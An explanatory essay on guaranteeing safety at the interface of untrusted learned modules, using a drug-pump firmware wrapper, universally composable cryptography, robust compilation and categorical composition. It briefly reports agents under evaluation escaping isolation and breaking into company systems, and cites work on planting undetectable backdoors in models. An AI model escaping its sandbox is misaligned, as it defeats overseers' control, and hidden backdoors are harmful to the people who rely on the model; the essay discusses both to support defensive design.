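# Treating learned modules as adversaries: guarantees at the interface that need no trust in what is inside

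## What does it mean to treat a learned module as an adversary?

A learned module is a component of a computer system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a written specification. Engineers can run such a network, measure it and read every number inside it, and still have no good account of what it will do on an input nobody has tried. They can study the inside until it makes sense, or they can leave the inside alone, surround the network with ordinary software that people can check, and prove that the whole system stays within stated bounds whatever the network does. The reasoning behind such guarantees comes from computer security and cryptography, where designers have long had to build on parts they could not trust.

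In a hospital pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein, a learned controller might read the patient's measurements and propose a rate. A short piece of handwritten firmware (software built into the device) sits between the controller and the motor. It raises any rate below 2 units an hour to 2, cuts any rate above 10 to 10, and passes on the rest unchanged. If the controller sends nothing, or something that isn't a number, the firmware delivers 2.

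The controller is the learned module. Its *interface* is all the inputs it can receive and outputs it can send. In this pump, measurements go in and one message comes out. The firmware is the *wrapper*, the trusted part of the system that surrounds the module and handles everything crossing the interface. A *specification* is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "the delivered rate must stay within the range 2 to 10". The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It includes the firmware, the chip that runs it and the motor that turns the firmware's command into a flow. The pump is built this way to keep the controller out of the trusted computing base.

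### Two claims about one pump

An engineer who wants to reassure the hospital could try to prove that the module, a trained network M₀, satisfies its specification S. This claim is about one particular network, and whether it is true depends on that network's parameters.

Or the engineer could try to prove that *for every module M of this type, the wrapper C with M inside satisfies P*, written ∀M: C[M] ⊨ P. This worst-case guarantee covers every behaviour of the module, not only its typical behaviour, and proving it requires no knowledge of the module's insides.

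Compiler researchers have an exact version of this idea. A compiler translates a program into machine code, which may then run joined to hostile code. In *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018) define a property as a set of allowed traces, where a trace is the record of events in one run. A partial program "robustly satisfies" a property when the program, joined to any surrounding code, produces only traces in the set. For the pump, this means that for every module M, every trace t that the combination C[M] can produce belongs to P. (The paper uses these letters differently, with P for the trusted program and C for the hostile code.)

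The proof for the pump is short because there are only four cases to check. The firmware raises a number below 2 to 2, uses a number from 2 to 10 as the rate, lowers a number above 10 to 10, and runs at 2 if it gets no message or an invalid one. All four results lie in the range, and the proof doesn't depend on the controller's accuracy or training data. The patient therefore receives between 48 and 240 units in any full day of running, and the hospital can retrain the controller, or buy another from a different supplier, without redoing the proof.

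The engineer fixes C before M is made, so whoever makes M may have read every line of the firmware. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) assumes a similar opponent, with full knowledge of an agent's source code and default configuration.

P does not guarantee that the patient gets the right dose. If a patient needs 3 units an hour and the controller proposes 10, the firmware delivers 10 every hour and P still holds. The engineer can't fix this by making P require the right dose, because the firmware would then have to check whether a dose is right, and if it could work out the right dose on its own, the controller would be largely unnecessary.

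The words "of this type" also impose a condition. M can be any rule, with or without memory and randomness, that turns the measurements so far into a message, but it cannot be a controller with a private wire to the motor. *Robustly Safe Compilation or, Efficient, Provably Secure Compilation* (2018) gives the example of a banking function that asks for a PIN before any withdrawal of more than 10 euros. An attacker who can jump into the middle of the machine code can avoid the PIN by setting a large amount and then entering directly at the branch for small ones. The function protects large withdrawals only if callers enter at its start, so it does not have this property robustly. The pump would fail in the same way if the controller shared memory with the firmware and could overwrite the limit of 10.

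### What still needs trust

Proving the claim about the wrapper therefore moves the burden onto the trusted computing base rather than removing it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and several other institutions, applies this to AI agents, in which a language model carries out tasks by calling software tools. The paper's trusted computing base contains the operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the model, the component that permits or rejects each action, and the policy itself.

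The policy is easy to forget. In the pump it consists of two numbers, and if a technician enters 100 where the clinicians meant 10, the firmware will enforce 100. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what people intended.

The module may also attack the trusted parts, so they have to withstand hostile input. The same paper cites the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents under internal evaluation got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at both companies. A proof that assumed perfect isolation would have been valid but would not have applied to the real system, because the isolation failed.

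*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, calls the language model an untrusted code generator but puts the model's weights inside the trusted computing base. Both can be right, because a trusted computing base is defined for a particular guarantee. The controller's weights are outside it for "the rate stays between 2 and 10" but inside it for "the patient gets the right dose", because that outcome depends on them.

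### Hostile, manipulated or merely broken

In a proof, an adversary is a component that may behave in any way the proof's assumptions permit, whether or not it has hostile aims. Suppose the controller proposes 400 units an hour. Somebody may have trained it to do harm, it may have received a forged sensor reading, or its training data may have contained a misplaced decimal point. The firmware delivers 10 in each case, so the engineer doesn't have to find out the cause.

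*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the same position. Its requirements apply whether a forbidden action comes from outside manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives, and it neither assumes nor excludes that the model is already misaligned. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compares the language model to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email. An operating system should stay secure even when that happens, and an agent's protections should likewise hold even if an attacker controls the model. Research on AI control, which designs safeguards for models that may act against their operators' wishes, takes the same worst-case approach.

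An engineer who treats a learned module as an adversary can't rely on some protections that work well against accidents. A checksum, a short code computed from a message, detects when electrical noise has garbled a proposal on its way to the firmware. But it doesn't detect a bad proposal from the controller itself, which can attach a correct checksum to 400 as easily as to 4. A cheaper design might do if the engineer knew that the controller failed only by accident, but usually the engineer doesn't know that.

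### Why testing gives a different assurance

For language models, a proof of the claim about the module cannot replace the wrapper. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) states that nobody can prove that such a model will always enforce a policy correctly, and that a model that blocks unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1%. Listing rules in the model's instructions does not solve this, because instructions are an input to the module and not a wrapper around it. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) objects that such a list relies on the untrusted component to police itself.

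People can test the controller to estimate how often it errs. If 3,000 test doses, drawn at random from ordinary use, are all correct, we can be 95% confident that the controller errs in fewer than about one such case in a thousand. But a controller that sets the rate once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, so this result is compatible with more than one wrong dose a day. The estimate also applies only to cases like those tested.

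Such checks fail on rare inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside trainer and tests it on held-out data. The test measures accuracy well enough but misses wrong behaviour on unusual customers. They also prove that, for certain training methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a hidden defect that no efficient inspection of the network will find. However, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct a defect that entered only through the training labels.

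Attack exercises have a similar limit, and an old one. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, discussed the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computer systems. When a team succeeds, it has found a flaw. When it fails, Anderson wrote, one can say only that the security state of the system is unknown. (No known team had failed at that date.)

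A hospital would want the test as well as the proof, because testing gives evidence about whether the dose is right, which the firmware's guarantee does not address.

### Safety and liveness

The properties we might want a wrapper to guarantee are usually divided into *safety properties*, which require that a stated bad event never happens, and *liveness properties*, which require that a stated good event eventually happens. This division goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in 1977. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider gave the definitions that people now use. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences.

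- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatever has some continuation that puts the run in P.

"The rate never exceeds 10" is a safety property. If the pump delivers 12 at 2:05, it violates the property at that moment, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The controller eventually settles on a steady rate" is a liveness property. No finite record can refute it, because the rate may still settle no matter how long it has varied. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example is total correctness, which requires that a program never stop with a wrong answer (safety) and that it eventually stop (liveness).

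The division matters because a worst-case module may do nothing forever. A wrapper can block bad events, but it can't make the module produce a good one. So the wrapper can guarantee a liveness property only where it can bring about the good event by itself. The pump firmware does this to a limited extent when it delivers 2 units an hour to a patient whose controller has stopped sending output.

Adding a deadline turns the liveness property "the alarm eventually sounds" into a safety property, "the alarm sounds within 60 seconds of a fault", because any violation is certain once the 60 seconds have passed. Firmware with a clock and its own means of detecting the fault can guarantee this property by sounding the alarm itself.

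Secrecy doesn't fit neatly into either category. *Robustly Safe Compilation* notes that noninterference, the usual formal version of secrecy, is not a safety property, because we have to compare several runs to see whether a secret affects what an outsider observes. Abate and colleagues explain that protecting properties of single runs only requires confining the hostile code and keeping it from altering the trusted program's data, while secrecy also requires hiding that data. For example, a controller could encode a patient's diagnosis in the decimal places of its proposed rates while keeping every rate between 2 and 10.

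### Where the stance comes from

Anderson's report is one origin of this idea. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A barrier around the machine would not help, because the "malicious user" already had a legitimate account. The panel behind the report proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to access data, other programs or devices. The monitor must be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough to analyze completely. The panel assumed a malicious user when designing the system, but did not claim that most users were malicious.

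Distributed computing adopted the same stance to deal with ordinary malfunctions. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that a faulty processor can defeat any traditional three-processor method by sending different information to the other two. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. In 1982, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, recast the problem as one of generals who must agree on a plan while the traitors among them "may do anything they wish". Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the only other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat". One of the two is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. With unsigned messages, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. The paper's stated aim is to make computers reliable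 when some of their parts malfunction, and the traitors represent broken parts that may do anything.

*Dropbear* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2022) applies this to learned models. Several independently owned models answer the same request, and the design assumes that at most f of the machines running them are untrustworthy, however an attacker compromised them. If f + 1 machines agree on a result, within a set tolerance, at least one of them is trustworthy. This gives some assurance about the answer itself, which the pump firmware cannot offer, but it depends on a limit on how many modules are bad, which the pump, with its one controller, does not need.

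Cryptographers similarly assume that an adversary controls some of the participants in a protocol and decides every message they send. They must then prove that the honest participants are still protected. *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security* (2024) connects this approach with the guarantees that Abate and colleagues define for programs linked to hostile code.

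## How does universally composable cryptography prove safety against any behaviour?

A protocol is a set of programs that run on separate machines and exchange messages. To define its security, cryptographers often describe what would happen if everyone could hand the job to a perfectly honest helper, then prove that the real protocol is no worse. This spares them from listing everything an attacker must not achieve, since such lists tend to leave things out. In *Universally Composable Security*, Canetti (2001) traces this approach to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1987. He contributes a version in which the proof still holds when the protocol runs inside a larger system that nobody has described in advance.

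Earlier security definitions covered one run of one protocol by itself. Canetti points to natural protocols that satisfy such a definition but become insecure when just two copies run at the same time under a coordinated attack.

### The real system and the ideal one

The real system contains the protocol π, an adversary A and an environment E. The adversary controls the corrupted parties and has whatever power over the network the designer grants it. To corrupt a party, A sends it a new program, which the party runs from then on. That program can be anything that runs in reasonable time, so this is the cryptographic form of "for every module M".

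The environment E stands for everything outside the protocol, including its users, other protocols and other attackers. It chooses the honest parties' inputs, reads their outputs and can exchange messages with A at any moment. The machines take turns, and whichever receives a message runs next. E goes first and ends the run by outputting a single bit, which we can read as its guess about which system it interacted with.

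In the ideal system, an *ideal functionality* F, an imagined and perfectly trusted component, takes everyone's inputs and returns the right outputs. F also exchanges messages with the attacker. The designer accepts that the attacker learns whatever F sends it and has whatever control F's accepted messages give it. Together, this information and control make up the *permitted influence*. The attacker in this system is the *simulator* S, an algorithm that must use only the permitted influence to show E everything that A would have shown it.

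Canetti's definition is that π realises F if

∀A ∃S ∀E: | Pr[E outputs 1 with π and A] − Pr[E outputs 1 with F and S] | is negligible.

All of these algorithms run in polynomial time. The difference is "negligible" if, for every constant c, it eventually stays below 1/nᶜ as the security parameter n (for example, the length of a key) grows.

S can depend on A but must be fixed before E is chosen, so it can't be tailored to what E will check. In the older definition that Canetti started from, the environment supplied inputs at the beginning and collected outputs at the end, so a simulator could run the attacker, rewind it to an earlier point and try again. In the newer definition, E exchanges messages with S throughout the run, so S cannot take back anything it has already sent.

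In a simpler style of definition, an attacker plays a game against a referee, and security means that no attacker wins too often. Canetti, Stoughton and Varia note in *EasyUC* that these games need only one "for every" quantifier but often can't express tasks where secrecy and correctness depend on each other.

### Four bits under a one-time pad

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the message 1011. They already share a random key, 0110, that nobody else knows. Alice XORs the message with the key, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree, and sends the resulting ciphertext, 1101. Bob XORs the ciphertext with the key and gets 1011 back. We assume an attacker can read and delay the ciphertext but can't change it.

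The ideal functionality F takes 1011 from Alice and notifies the attacker that a four-bit message is waiting. When the attacker releases the message, F gives it to Bob. The attacker can therefore learn only that a four-bit message exists and control only when it arrives.

The simulator S has to show the attacker a ciphertext without access to the message, so it shows four random bits, say 0010. When the attacker lets the ciphertext through, S tells F to release the message.

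E can't tell the two systems apart, even though it chose Alice's message, 1011. In the real system, exactly one key turns 1011 into each possible ciphertext (for 0010 it is 1001), so each of the 16 ciphertexts appears with probability 1/16. In the ideal system, S also picks each ciphertext with probability 1/16. Bob outputs 1011 in both systems. The difference in the definition is therefore exactly zero, even if E has unlimited computing power.

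If Alice uses the same key again for the message 0010, the second ciphertext is 0100. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves 1001, the XOR of the two messages. Suppose E picks two messages at random and outputs 1 whenever the XOR of the ciphertexts matches the XOR of the messages. They always match in the real system. In the ideal system, S has no information about the messages, so they match with probability 1/16 whatever S does. The probability that E outputs 1 therefore differs by 15/16 between the two systems, so the proof for one message doesn't extend to two.

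The proof depends just as much on the assumption about the channel. If an attacker could change the last bit of the ciphertext, 1101 would become 1100 and Bob would read 1010. F never delivers a message that Alice didn't send, so E would immediately detect the difference.

### Why one adversary is enough

The definition requires a simulator for every possible adversary, but it is enough to find one for the *dummy adversary*. Canetti and Herzog (2004), in *The Dummy Adversary*, describe this adversary as a proxy for the environment E. It reports every message it receives to E and follows E's instructions.

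Suppose the simulator S works against the dummy adversary. To build a simulator for any other adversary A, we run A itself and connect it to S, which plays the part of the protocol. If some environment E could distinguish this simulation from the real protocol running with A, then E and A together would form an environment E′ that attacks through the dummy and distinguishes S's simulation from the real protocol. We assumed that no environment could do this.

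The environment can therefore contain the whole attack strategy, and the definition simplifies to "there is an S such that for every E the difference is negligible".

### Joining protocols together

Suppose a larger protocol ρ calls F as a subroutine, and let ρ^(F→π) be the same protocol with every call to F replaced by a call to π, which realises F. By Canetti's composition theorem, ρ^(F→π) *emulates* ρ, which means that for every adversary against ρ^(F→π) there is an adversary against ρ such that no environment can tell the two systems apart, except with negligible probability. If ρ realises another functionality G, so does ρ^(F→π). The designer of ρ can therefore reason as if F really existed.

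To see why, suppose an efficient environment E could detect the replacement of a single call to F. E and the rest of ρ together form a larger environment, E*, which interacts with either π and the dummy adversary or F and its simulator. E* gives the same answer as E, so it could distinguish π from F. But π realises F, so no efficient environment can do that.

When there are many calls, we replace them one at a time. If each replacement changes E's probability of outputting 1 by at most ε, then t replacements change it by at most tε. For example, if each of a thousand replacements changes the probability by at most one in a billion, the total change is at most one in a million. The argument mostly consists of redrawing the boundary between the environment and the rest of the system, and it depends very little on cryptography. This suggests that it should work in general for systems drawn as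 boxes and wires.

The copies must not share anything, though. The basic theorem does not cover two protocols that use the same long-term key or random string, and Canetti refers readers to other papers that extend it to that case.

*EasyUC* applies the whole procedure to the one-time pad, using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. The pad there uses elements of an algebraic group instead of bit strings. Canetti and colleagues first proved, without assuming that any problem is hard, that the pad realises secure messaging when Alice and Bob get their key from an ideal key-exchange functionality. Separately, they proved that the Diffie–Hellman protocol realises ideal key exchange, provided that a standard problem about exponents is hard. They then verified the instance of the composition theorem that joins the two results. The software does not check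 how long the algorithms run, so people must still check by hand that the simulator is efficient.

### A key can be safe until somebody uses it

Quantum key distribution, which Bennett and Brassard proposed in 1984, shows what can go wrong without such a theorem. Alice and Bob exchange signals encoded in, for example, the polarisation of photons, and extract a key that should stay secret even from an eavesdropper, Eve, with unlimited computing power. Early security proofs typically bounded how much Eve could learn by measuring whatever she held when the protocol finished.

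That is reasonable if Alice and Bob never use the key. But Eve doesn't have to measure her photons when the protocol finishes. She can store them until someone uses the key, and then decide how to measure them.

In a toy case, the key has two bits, b and x, and Eve holds one photon that encodes x. If b is 0, the photon is polarised vertically or horizontally, and if b is 1, it is polarised along one of the two diagonals. Without b, no measurement lets Eve guess x correctly more than about 85% of the time. Alice then uses the key as a one-time pad on a message whose first bit everybody knows, perhaps because every message starts the same way. Eve compares that bit with the first bit of the ciphertext and gets b. She sets her detector to match, measures x with certainty and decrypts the second bit of the message.

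With a properly secret key, learning b would tell Eve nothing about x. Nobody would have accepted a leak as large as 85%, but with longer keys the leak can look tiny before the key is used and the damage afterwards can still be large.

Universal composability doesn't have this gap, because E receives the finished key from Alice and Bob and can keep exchanging messages with the adversary afterwards. To fool E in the toy case, the simulator would have to prepare a photon that matches a key it has no access to. Ben-Or and colleagues showed in 2005 that many key-distribution protocols satisfy a quantum version of Canetti's definition, as reported in *Universally Composable Quantum Multi-Party Computation* (Unruh, 2009). The keys from those protocols were fine, although the earlier kind of proof had guaranteed too little to show it.

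Ordinary key exchange had a similar problem. Canetti notes that the original definitions allowed protocols that fail to protect communication even when Alice and Bob combine them with secure encryption.

Unruh describes the same delayed-measurement trick in a protocol for another task. The recipient is supposed to measure the photons on arrival but could keep them until the sender announces how she prepared them. The remedy is to make the recipient commit to his measurement results before the announcement.

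### What setup assumptions add to the trusted part

A commitment is a digital sealed envelope. The recipient can't read the value inside until the sender opens it, and the sender can't change that value. Protocols can meet ordinary security definitions for commitments. But Jost and Maurer recount in *Overcoming Impossibility Results in Composable Security using Interval-Wise Guarantees* that no protocol achieves universally composable commitments unless the parties start with some extra help. They add that Lindell extended this impossibility result to any similar framework that relies on an efficient simulator.

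The proof fails at the simulator, S. Suppose a corrupted sender commits to a bit. The ideal functionality needs to receive that bit immediately, so S must work it out from the sender's messages. S can't rewind the sender, and it has no information that an honest recipient lacks. So if S can work out the bit, a dishonest recipient could run the same procedure, and the commitment wouldn't hide the bit.

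A *setup assumption* gets around this by giving S an advantage that no real participant has. The usual one is a common reference string, a random-looking string that a trusted source publishes for everyone to read. In the ideal system, S generates the string itself and can keep a secret about it that lets S open envelopes. *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* (Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, 2002) bases its general constructions on such a string together with standard hardness assumptions. Whoever generates the string in the real world becomes part of the trusted computing base, because a dishonest generator could keep the same secret.

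Other assumptions put the trust elsewhere. Unruh mentions a physical strongbox, which requires trusting the lock, and proposals that use the limited speed of light. An early abstract of *Universally Composable Security* (2001) reports that practically any cryptographic task is possible in a synchronous network if only a minority of the participants are corrupted, so the assumption there is an honest majority.

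Jost and Maurer argue that some of these impossibilities come from the framework and don't indicate a real weakness. Suppose the attacker reads a ciphertext, then breaks into Bob's computer and gets the key. The simulator S has already shown a fake ciphertext and must now produce a key that fits it. This is easy for the one-time pad. If S showed 0010 and learns that the message was 1011, it reports the key 1001. But if the key has 128 bits and the message has 1,000, the possible keys can match the fake ciphertext to at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, so S almost certainly fails. It fails even though the message stayed secret until the break-in, as anyone would expect.

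Their alternative states separate guarantees for the intervals between such events, and the simulator has to be consistent only within each interval. This gives a composable form of commitment with no setup. Two people can use it to flip a fair coin over the telephone, but the results are too weak to serve as a common reference string.

### The pump's controller as a corrupted party

The drug pump from earlier fits this framework. The firmware is an honest party, and the learned controller is one that the adversary corrupted before the protocol started. The patient, the sensors and the hospital belong to the environment.

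In Canetti's basic model, when a machine stops without sending anything, the turn goes back to E, so firmware that waited for a silent controller would wait forever. We therefore have E send a tick at the end of every minute. The firmware then applies its usual rules to the first message, if any, that the controller sent in that minute.

The ideal functionality, F_dose, works as follows.

- When a reading x arrives from the sensors, F_dose sends x to the attacker.
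- It stores the first number v that the attacker sends back in that minute.
- At the tick it delivers v, raised to 2 or cut to 10 if it lies outside that range, or 2 if no number came.

The simulator S runs the controller inside itself and passes it each reading. If the controller's first dose message is a number, S sends that number to F_dose. If it is anything else, S sends 2. If the controller sends no dose message, S sends nothing to F_dose. S ignores any later dose messages in the same minute. It also relays messages between the controller and the outside world.

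If the controller proposes 400, S passes it on and F_dose delivers 10, as the firmware does. If the controller sends garbage or nothing, both systems deliver 2. The rates are identical at every tick, so the difference in the definition is exactly zero. This holds for any controller, however much computing power it has, and the proof needs no setup assumption.

The old guarantee follows from the new one. Let E output 1 if the delivered rate is ever below 2 or above 10. F_dose never delivers such a rate, so the real pump can't either.

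But the functionality also makes the attacker's permitted influence explicit. The attacker learns every reading and can choose any rate from 2 to 10 in every minute, using everything it has seen so far and any instructions from outside. A pump with no network connection is the special case where E never talks to the adversary. A hospital that finds this too permissive has to write a stricter functionality, such as one that rounds every rate to a whole number. The present firmware wouldn't realise that functionality, because E could have the controller request 4.7 and check whether the pump delivers 4.7.

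The composition theorem lets the hospital bound the total dose from many pumps. F_dose limits each pump to 240 units a day, so a ward with 20 pumps uses at most 4,800 units a day, even if all 20 controllers work together. This form of the theorem applies only if the firmware in each pump doesn't share a settings file with the others.

Composition preserves the guarantees that the hospital specified but adds no others. If two pumps feed the same patient, each can deliver 10 and still realise F_dose, but the patient gets 20. Limiting the total requires a separate functionality and a component that receives both rates.

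### Cryptography doesn't need the corrupted party's help

This translation is awkward because the hospital wants something from the controller, whereas Alice and Bob would lose nothing if there were no attacker on their one-time pad. Without the controller, the patient gets 2 units an hour indefinitely, and the hospital bought a controller because that isn't good enough.

The definition doesn't capture this, because a useless pump can pass the same test as the useful one. A pump whose firmware ignores the controller and always delivers 2 also realises F_dose. The simulator sends 2 every minute, whatever the controller proposed, and E sees the same rates in both systems.

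A cryptographic protocol normally fails that kind of test. If Bob's program always output 0000, E would send 1011 and receive 0000, which would identify the system as the real one. The definition covers the case where everyone is honest, and in that case the functionality fixes the outputs. To get the same protection for the pump, we would have to specify what an honest controller does. We trained a controller because we have no such specification.

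Moving the controller into the environment partly solves this. Its proposals become inputs to the firmware, and the functionality takes a proposal and returns the clamped rate, without any influence from the attacker. The pump that always delivers 2 now fails, because E proposes 7 and gets 2 where the functionality would return 7, while the real firmware still passes. This version guarantees that the wrapper leaves good proposals alone, but it doesn't show that 7 was a good proposal. Showing that requires a way to check the untrusted party's answers, which exists for certain kinds of task.

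The two fields also use the word "corrupted" differently. Cryptographers normally expect some parties to be honest and prove what happens when others are not. The only proof for the pump treats the controller as corrupted, though the hospital hopes the controller will behave better than that.

### The same theorem about compilers

The claim ∀M: C[M] ⊨ P came from research on compilers, and it turns out that the two fields had been proving much the same thing. Patrignani, Wahby and Künnemann (2019), in *Universal Composability is Secure Compilation*, set out the correspondence in a short paper:

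| Universal composability | Robust compilation |
|---|---|
| protocol | compiled program |
| adversary | hostile code linked to the compiled program |
| ideal functionality | source program |
| simulator | code linked to the source program |
| environment and its output | traces and the rules that produce them |

A compiler is robust in the relevant sense if, for any hostile code linked to the compiled program, some code linked to the source program would produce exactly the same behaviours. As in universal composability, for every attack on the concrete system there is an attack on the abstract one, and an observer can't tell the results apart.

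Patrignani, Künnemann and colleagues turned the analogy into a theorem in *Universal Composability Is Robust Compilation* (2024) and checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle. Under some simple conditions, a protocol realises a functionality if and only if the compiler that translates the functionality into the protocol robustly preserves all *hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of a program's traces, so it can also express secrecy. The theorem also refuted an earlier conjecture that universal composability corresponds to full abstraction, an older standard that requires compilation to preserve whether two programs are interchangeable.

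The theorem covers *perfect* emulation, where E's output has exactly the same distribution in both systems. Most practical cryptography has to settle for a negligible difference, and the authors left that case for later work. The pump doesn't have to settle for anything, since its difference is zero. If we treat F_dose as the source program and the firmware as its compiled form, the pump is the sort of case the theorem addresses, and everything that holds for F_dose against every attacker carries over to the firmware, including any secrecy. (F_dose happens to keep no secrets from the controller.)

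People usually write simulators by hand, and published proofs have contained mistakes. Backtranslation, a technique from compiler research, can help by building the abstract attack from the trace of the concrete one. Patrignani and colleagues used a simplified form of it to prove that a one-time commitment protocol is universally composable, both when the attacker must choose which parties to corrupt at the start and when it can corrupt them along the way. They then checked the two proofs with an automatic verification tool, which works with idealised symbols in place of actual bit strings.

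### AIOracles, where the model is under attack

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes cryptographic definitions for language models. It defines an *AIOracle* as a pair of procedures, LEARN and INFER. LEARN turns data into a model over one or more rounds. INFER takes a prompt, some context and the model, and returns a result. A predicate φ specifies whether a result is correct, useful and harmless for that prompt and context.

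The framework defines two games. In the completeness game, nobody interferes with the oracle. An efficient algorithm produces a prompt and context without seeing the model, the model answers, and the oracle is *p-complete* if φ accepts the answer with probability at least p. In the security game, an attacker chooses the prompt and wins if φ rejects the answer. The designer can also let the attacker see the trained model, replace training data, query the model beforehand or write the context. Trivial wins don't count, such as training the model to say that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can.

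The attacker's advantage is its probability of winning minus (1 − p), the failure rate allowed by the completeness requirement. If a model gives acceptable answers 98% of the time without an attacker, and an attacker can make it fail 30% of the time, the advantage is 0.28. The oracle is secure to level ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage greater than ε.

Villa and colleagues treat the model as the target of the attack. They define security as protection from malicious actors "other than the model itself", such as a user or the supplier of a tool. Their definition covers one model and the people who might manipulate it, whereas the proof for the pump covers every model that could sit behind the firmware. An attacker who can replace the training data in every round comes closer to covering every model, but the training procedure and INFER still run as designed. Their definition is also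 a game of the simpler kind, with no simulator or ideal functionality.

Another difference is that a wrapper can't enforce the predicate φ the way the firmware enforces a range. Villa and colleagues state that φ can't be implemented, because no algorithm decides what is useful or harmless. A definition can still use φ without an implementation.

Villa and colleagues split φ into two parts, φ₁ and φ₂, and use two oracles. A "creative" oracle proposes results that should satisfy φ₂, and a "boring" one accepts or rejects each proposal according to φ₁. If it rejects, the user gets an empty result. They give a theorem that if each oracle is complete and secure for its own part, the combination is complete and secure for φ.

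This is structured like a module and a wrapper, but the boring oracle may itself be a learned model, and the theorem assumes that it is secure. The authors expect it to be about as complex as the creative oracle. The assumption about the creative oracle covers only φ₂, so its proposals could all be both useful and harmful. A perfect boring oracle would then reject every proposal, and the user would get only empty results. That counts as complete only if φ accepts an empty answer, just as a pump that always delivers 2 is satisfactory only if the user asked for a rate between 2 and 10.

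## Does the proof carry over to any system drawn as boxes and wires?

Canetti proved his composition theorem for networks of interactive Turing machines, which are idealised computers that take turns running and send each other messages. A designer whose system works differently, perhaps because it has quantum parts or messages that arrive at unpredictable times, must prove the theorem again or at least check that the old proof still holds. But the proof hardly depends on the machines, since it mostly consists of moving the boundary between protocol and environment.

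Cryptographers have built several frameworks for secure composition, but Karvonen (2021) remarked in the talk *Categorical composable cryptography* that none had convinced the whole community. Broadbent and Karvonen (2022), in the full paper *Categorical Composable Cryptography*, leave the choice of machine open. A composition theorem holds for every system in which processes can be joined like boxes with wires and the attackers' options meet three conditions.

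### Boxes, wires and what may be joined

The structure is called a *symmetric monoidal category*, and it is easiest to understand through its diagrams. A box is a process, and a wire's type is the kind of thing that can pass along it. The notation f: X → Y means the box f takes something of type X and returns something of type Y. In the drug pump, the controller is a box M from readings to messages, and the firmware is a box C from messages to rates.

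We can join boxes in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, C∘M means "first M, then C", which makes sense only because M's output type is C's input type. In parallel, C⊗C is two copies of the firmware side by side, which turn a pair of messages into a pair of rates. A bare wire, written id, passes everything on unchanged. Wires may cross, and crossing the same two wires twice is the same as not crossing them.

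These operations obey a few rules. For example, (C∘M)⊗(C∘M) = (C⊗C)∘(M⊗M), which means that two finished pumps side by side are the same system as two controllers wired to two copies of the firmware. Both sides of the equation give the same drawing, so it needs no separate proof. *Foundations of Digital Circuits* (2025), which uses these diagrams for hardware, states the general principle that two composites are equal exactly when their diagrams connect the same boxes in the same way.

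Functions between sets satisfy the rules, and so do matrices, random processes and suitable networks of computers. A theorem that uses only these rules therefore holds for all of them.

### Protocols as conversions

Broadbent and Karvonen treat cryptography as converting one resource into another. A resource is something the parties already have, such as a shared key or a channel. If r is a resource of type X and f is a box from X to Y, then attaching f to r gives a resource of type Y, written R(f)r. The box f converts r into s if R(f)r = s.

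With several parties, the resource has a port for each party, and a protocol is a list of boxes, one for each party to attach to its port. For example, the one-time pad converts a shared key and a public channel into a private channel. Alice's box encrypts, Bob's box decrypts, and Eve's box discards her copy of the ciphertext.

Of course, Eve might keep the ciphertext. The definition of a conversion covers only what happens when everyone attaches the prescribed box.

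### Attack models

An *attack model* 𝒜 assigns to each process f the collection 𝒜(f) of behaviours that an adversary could substitute for f. It must satisfy three conditions.

- *Attackers may behave.* The process f is itself in 𝒜(f).
- *Attacks in sequence.* An attack on f followed by an attack on g is an attack on g∘f, and every attack on g∘f splits up in this way.
- *Attacks in parallel.* An attack on f beside an attack on g is an attack on f⊗g. Every attack on f⊗g consists of an attack on each process, followed by some joint attack on the wires that come out.

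The joint attack is included because attackers don't have to treat two protocols separately. They can, for instance, replay a message from one in the other.

In the minimal model, 𝒜(f) = {f}, so the party does exactly what the protocol prescribes. The maximal model lets the party replace f with any process in the category. To describe a system with one dishonest party, we give that party the maximal model and everyone else the minimal one.

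Now suppose f converts r into s, where s has type Y. The conversion is *secure* against 𝒜 if, for every attack a in 𝒜(f) that fits onto r, there is an attack b in 𝒜(id) on the type Y such that

R(a)r = R(b)s.

The left side is the real resource under attack. On the right, the attackers have only the ideal resource s. The bare wire, id, is the protocol in which every party does nothing, so 𝒜(id) contains whatever the attackers can do to s through its ports. In universal composability terms, b is the simulator. The definition no longer needs an environment because none could tell equal resources apart.

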